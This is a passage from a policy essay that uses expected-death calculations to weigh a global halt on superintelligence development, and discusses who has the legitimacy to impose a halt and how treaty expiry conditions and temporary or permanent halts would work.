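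The left-hand column shows the risk that the halt removes, which may be much less than the total risk. If the chance of extinction were 20 per cent both before and after a ten-year halt, the halt would have caused deaths without making anyone safer.

The possibility of abuse shortens these break-even delays. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the halt body would start a war that killed 200 million people, that would add 20 million expected deaths. For a halt that removes one percentage point of risk, and assuming AI would prevent all deaths, the break-even delay would fall from 1.3 years to just under one year. A 40 per cent chance of such a war would cancel the whole benefit, however short the halt.

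The sum leaves out several important things:

- **Years of life.** It counts a death at 90 the same as a death at 9. Extinction would kill children along with everyone else, while many of the people who die in an ordinary year are old. Counting years would therefore favour a halt if AI only gave people a few more years, but it could favour speed if AI let them live for centuries.
- **Future people.** Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. Anyone who gives those generations much weight will accept a far longer delay to reduce the risk.
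- **Harms that don't kill.** A delay could mean more years of pain, disability and poverty. On the other side, a halt could spare people from losing their jobs to AI. A halt body that spied on everyone might kill nobody and still do great harm.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately considers only people who already exist. In a note posted with the paper, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says other important factors would affect the best timing. He cites his 2003 paper, which found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for the sake of future people if the delays made extinction less likely.

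But even people who give weight to the future may have reason to launch before the risk is close to zero, because humanity could destroy itself in some other way during the delay. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the risk of launching superintelligence against the dangers that build up while people wait. It might then make sense to keep waiting only while another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by more than that year's risk from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also warned that people who cared mainly about their own survival should accept bigger gambles.

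Aaronson's "Faust parameter" of 2 per cent is the highest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. A 2 per cent chance of extinction equals 160 million expected deaths among people alive today.

In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that this was a risk he might accept, not his estimate of the danger. He also put the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction at around 2 per cent. He thought it about as likely, or perhaps more likely, to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

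To decide when to stop AI, a halt body would need a figure for how much risk other people should have to bear. Neither Bostrom's 97 per cent nor Aaronson's 2 per cent provides one.

### Why a favourable sum gives nobody the right to rule

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. In *Full speed ahead!*, he also criticises the paper for assuming that people care mainly about having long and pleasant lives. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000.

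Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same gap. A heart patient decides about her own operation, but a company that launches superintelligence or a Council that bans it decides for other people.

If a Council published an excellent calculation showing that a three-year halt would save 200 million lives on balance, developers would have a strong reason to stop. But the calculation wouldn't show that the Council was entitled to order them to. Officials in Japan or at the African Union could reach the same result, and they wouldn't all gain legitimate authority over AI.

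People would also disagree about which figures to use in the calculation. Someone who thinks a halt would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points and that AI would prevent all deaths gets a break-even delay of seven weeks, while someone who thinks it would reduce the risk by five points and that AI would prevent a tenth of deaths gets 65 years. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and the people affected by the result have good reason to want a say in choosing the figures.

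A halt body that did more harm than good would normally fail Buchanan and Keohane's test of comparative benefit, and this would count against it. Doing more good than harm can help it pass that test, but not their other tests.

### Limits that would make the power less dangerous

Governments could reduce the risks of a halt body by limiting its powers, most simply by giving it authority only to stop AI. Under Buterin's proposal, signatures would authorise all industrial AI chips or none, so the signers could not favour one company or country. A government that gained control of a signer could threaten to stop everyone's AI, but carrying out the threat would also stop its own industrial chips. In Scherz's view, a body with less power also has fewer standards to meet.

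A body with no power to make exceptions cannot spare hospitals from a halt. MIRI's technical body could exempt medical technology, which would save lives but would also give companies a reason to bribe or lobby it. Publishing the rules for exceptions in advance and letting an outside court review them would reduce the temptation to do so.

#### When the halt should end

A halt body could also lose its powers on a fixed date unless governments renewed them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how earlier treaties end, including agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly covered how a single country could leave.

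Finke considers several conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training and judges them by four standards. Accuracy means that the condition tracks the real danger, and verifiability that everyone can tell whether it has been met. The others are how much control the condition leaves to national governments and whether it has worked in earlier agreements. Four of the options received these grades:

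| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | National control | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | High | Medium | High |
| AI has caused no incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| The world is better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

People could try to manipulate any of the conditions for ending a halt. Developers might pass the required safety tests without making their systems much safer. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could cause AI incidents on purpose. If the halt could end only after a particular country joined a global project, that country could prolong the halt by staying out.

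The global project that Scher and colleagues propose as one of the conditions for ending their treaty would create another danger. Finke warns that it could become very powerful compared with any single country. If the halt body also ran the project, it would lose the safeguard of having authority only to stop AI.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

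A country could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. Members would therefore have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Finke would drop the right to leave if no such country existed.

This would be much easier to end than MIRI's treaty, which has no end date and requires twelve months' notice. It could also end too soon. If the United States and China disagreed about the safety conditions, developers might restart while the risk was still high. Before then, companies confident that the limits would expire could prepare for a rapid restart.

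With an expiry date, people who want to continue the halt must explain why it is still necessary. That is reasonable when they hold so much power, but it doesn't guarantee that the halt will end. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

#### Paying for the delay

Nozick thought that people who forbid risky acts owe compensation to some of those they restrict. Paying it would also strengthen the case for a halt body. If governments had to pay hospitals and displaced researchers for every month of a halt, they would have a reason to keep it short, though the money would not help a patient who died waiting.

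Some of it could go to medical research that does not need advanced AI. Bostrom argues that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence with less risk of death than they now face in ten. Better medicine would help to make up for the delay by keeping more people alive until AI was safe enough.

### Temporary and permanent halts

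A five-year halt and a permanent one might look identical for the first five years, but they can differ greatly in how many lives they save or lose. Suppose launching superintelligence today carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, five years of safety research would cut that to 5 per cent, and AI would prevent half of all deaths.

| | Lives saved by reducing extinction risk | Lives lost by not having AI | Balance |
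|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year halt | 400 million | 155 million | 245 million saved |
| Permanent halt | 800 million | 4 billion | 3.2 billion lost |

A permanent halt would remove all ten points of risk, but everyone alive today would eventually die, and AI would have prevented half of those deaths. On these figures, a halt planned for five years would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent was below about 7 per cent. The rules for ending a halt are therefore at least as important as the decision to start one.

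The result changes if AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths. A permanent halt would then lose as many lives as it saved, 800 million, while the five-year halt would save about 370 million more than it lost. Counting future people would favour both halts over an immediate launch, but it would also make the losses from a permanent ban larger than those in the table, because later generations would go without AI too.

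The best argument for a temporary halt is that developers can resume work if the danger turns out to be small, and governments can extend the halt if it turns out to be large. An unnecessary halt would still not be fully reversible, because people whom AI might have saved would have died in the meantime. A permanent halt gives up most of this flexibility, although a later generation might repeal it, whereas nobody could undo extinction.

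Bostrom describes a pause in which a leading company uses its lead to do extra safety work and resumes when a competitor catches up. If American and Chinese developers were level, neither could pause alone without falling behind, but their governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is more likely to become permanent, because development could not continue anywhere else.

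Governments would also have to preserve the means to restart AI development. They could store chips under seal instead of destroying them, and keep paying researchers to study safety. But a country with stored chips could break the agreement quickly, so its rivals might insist on destroying the chips.
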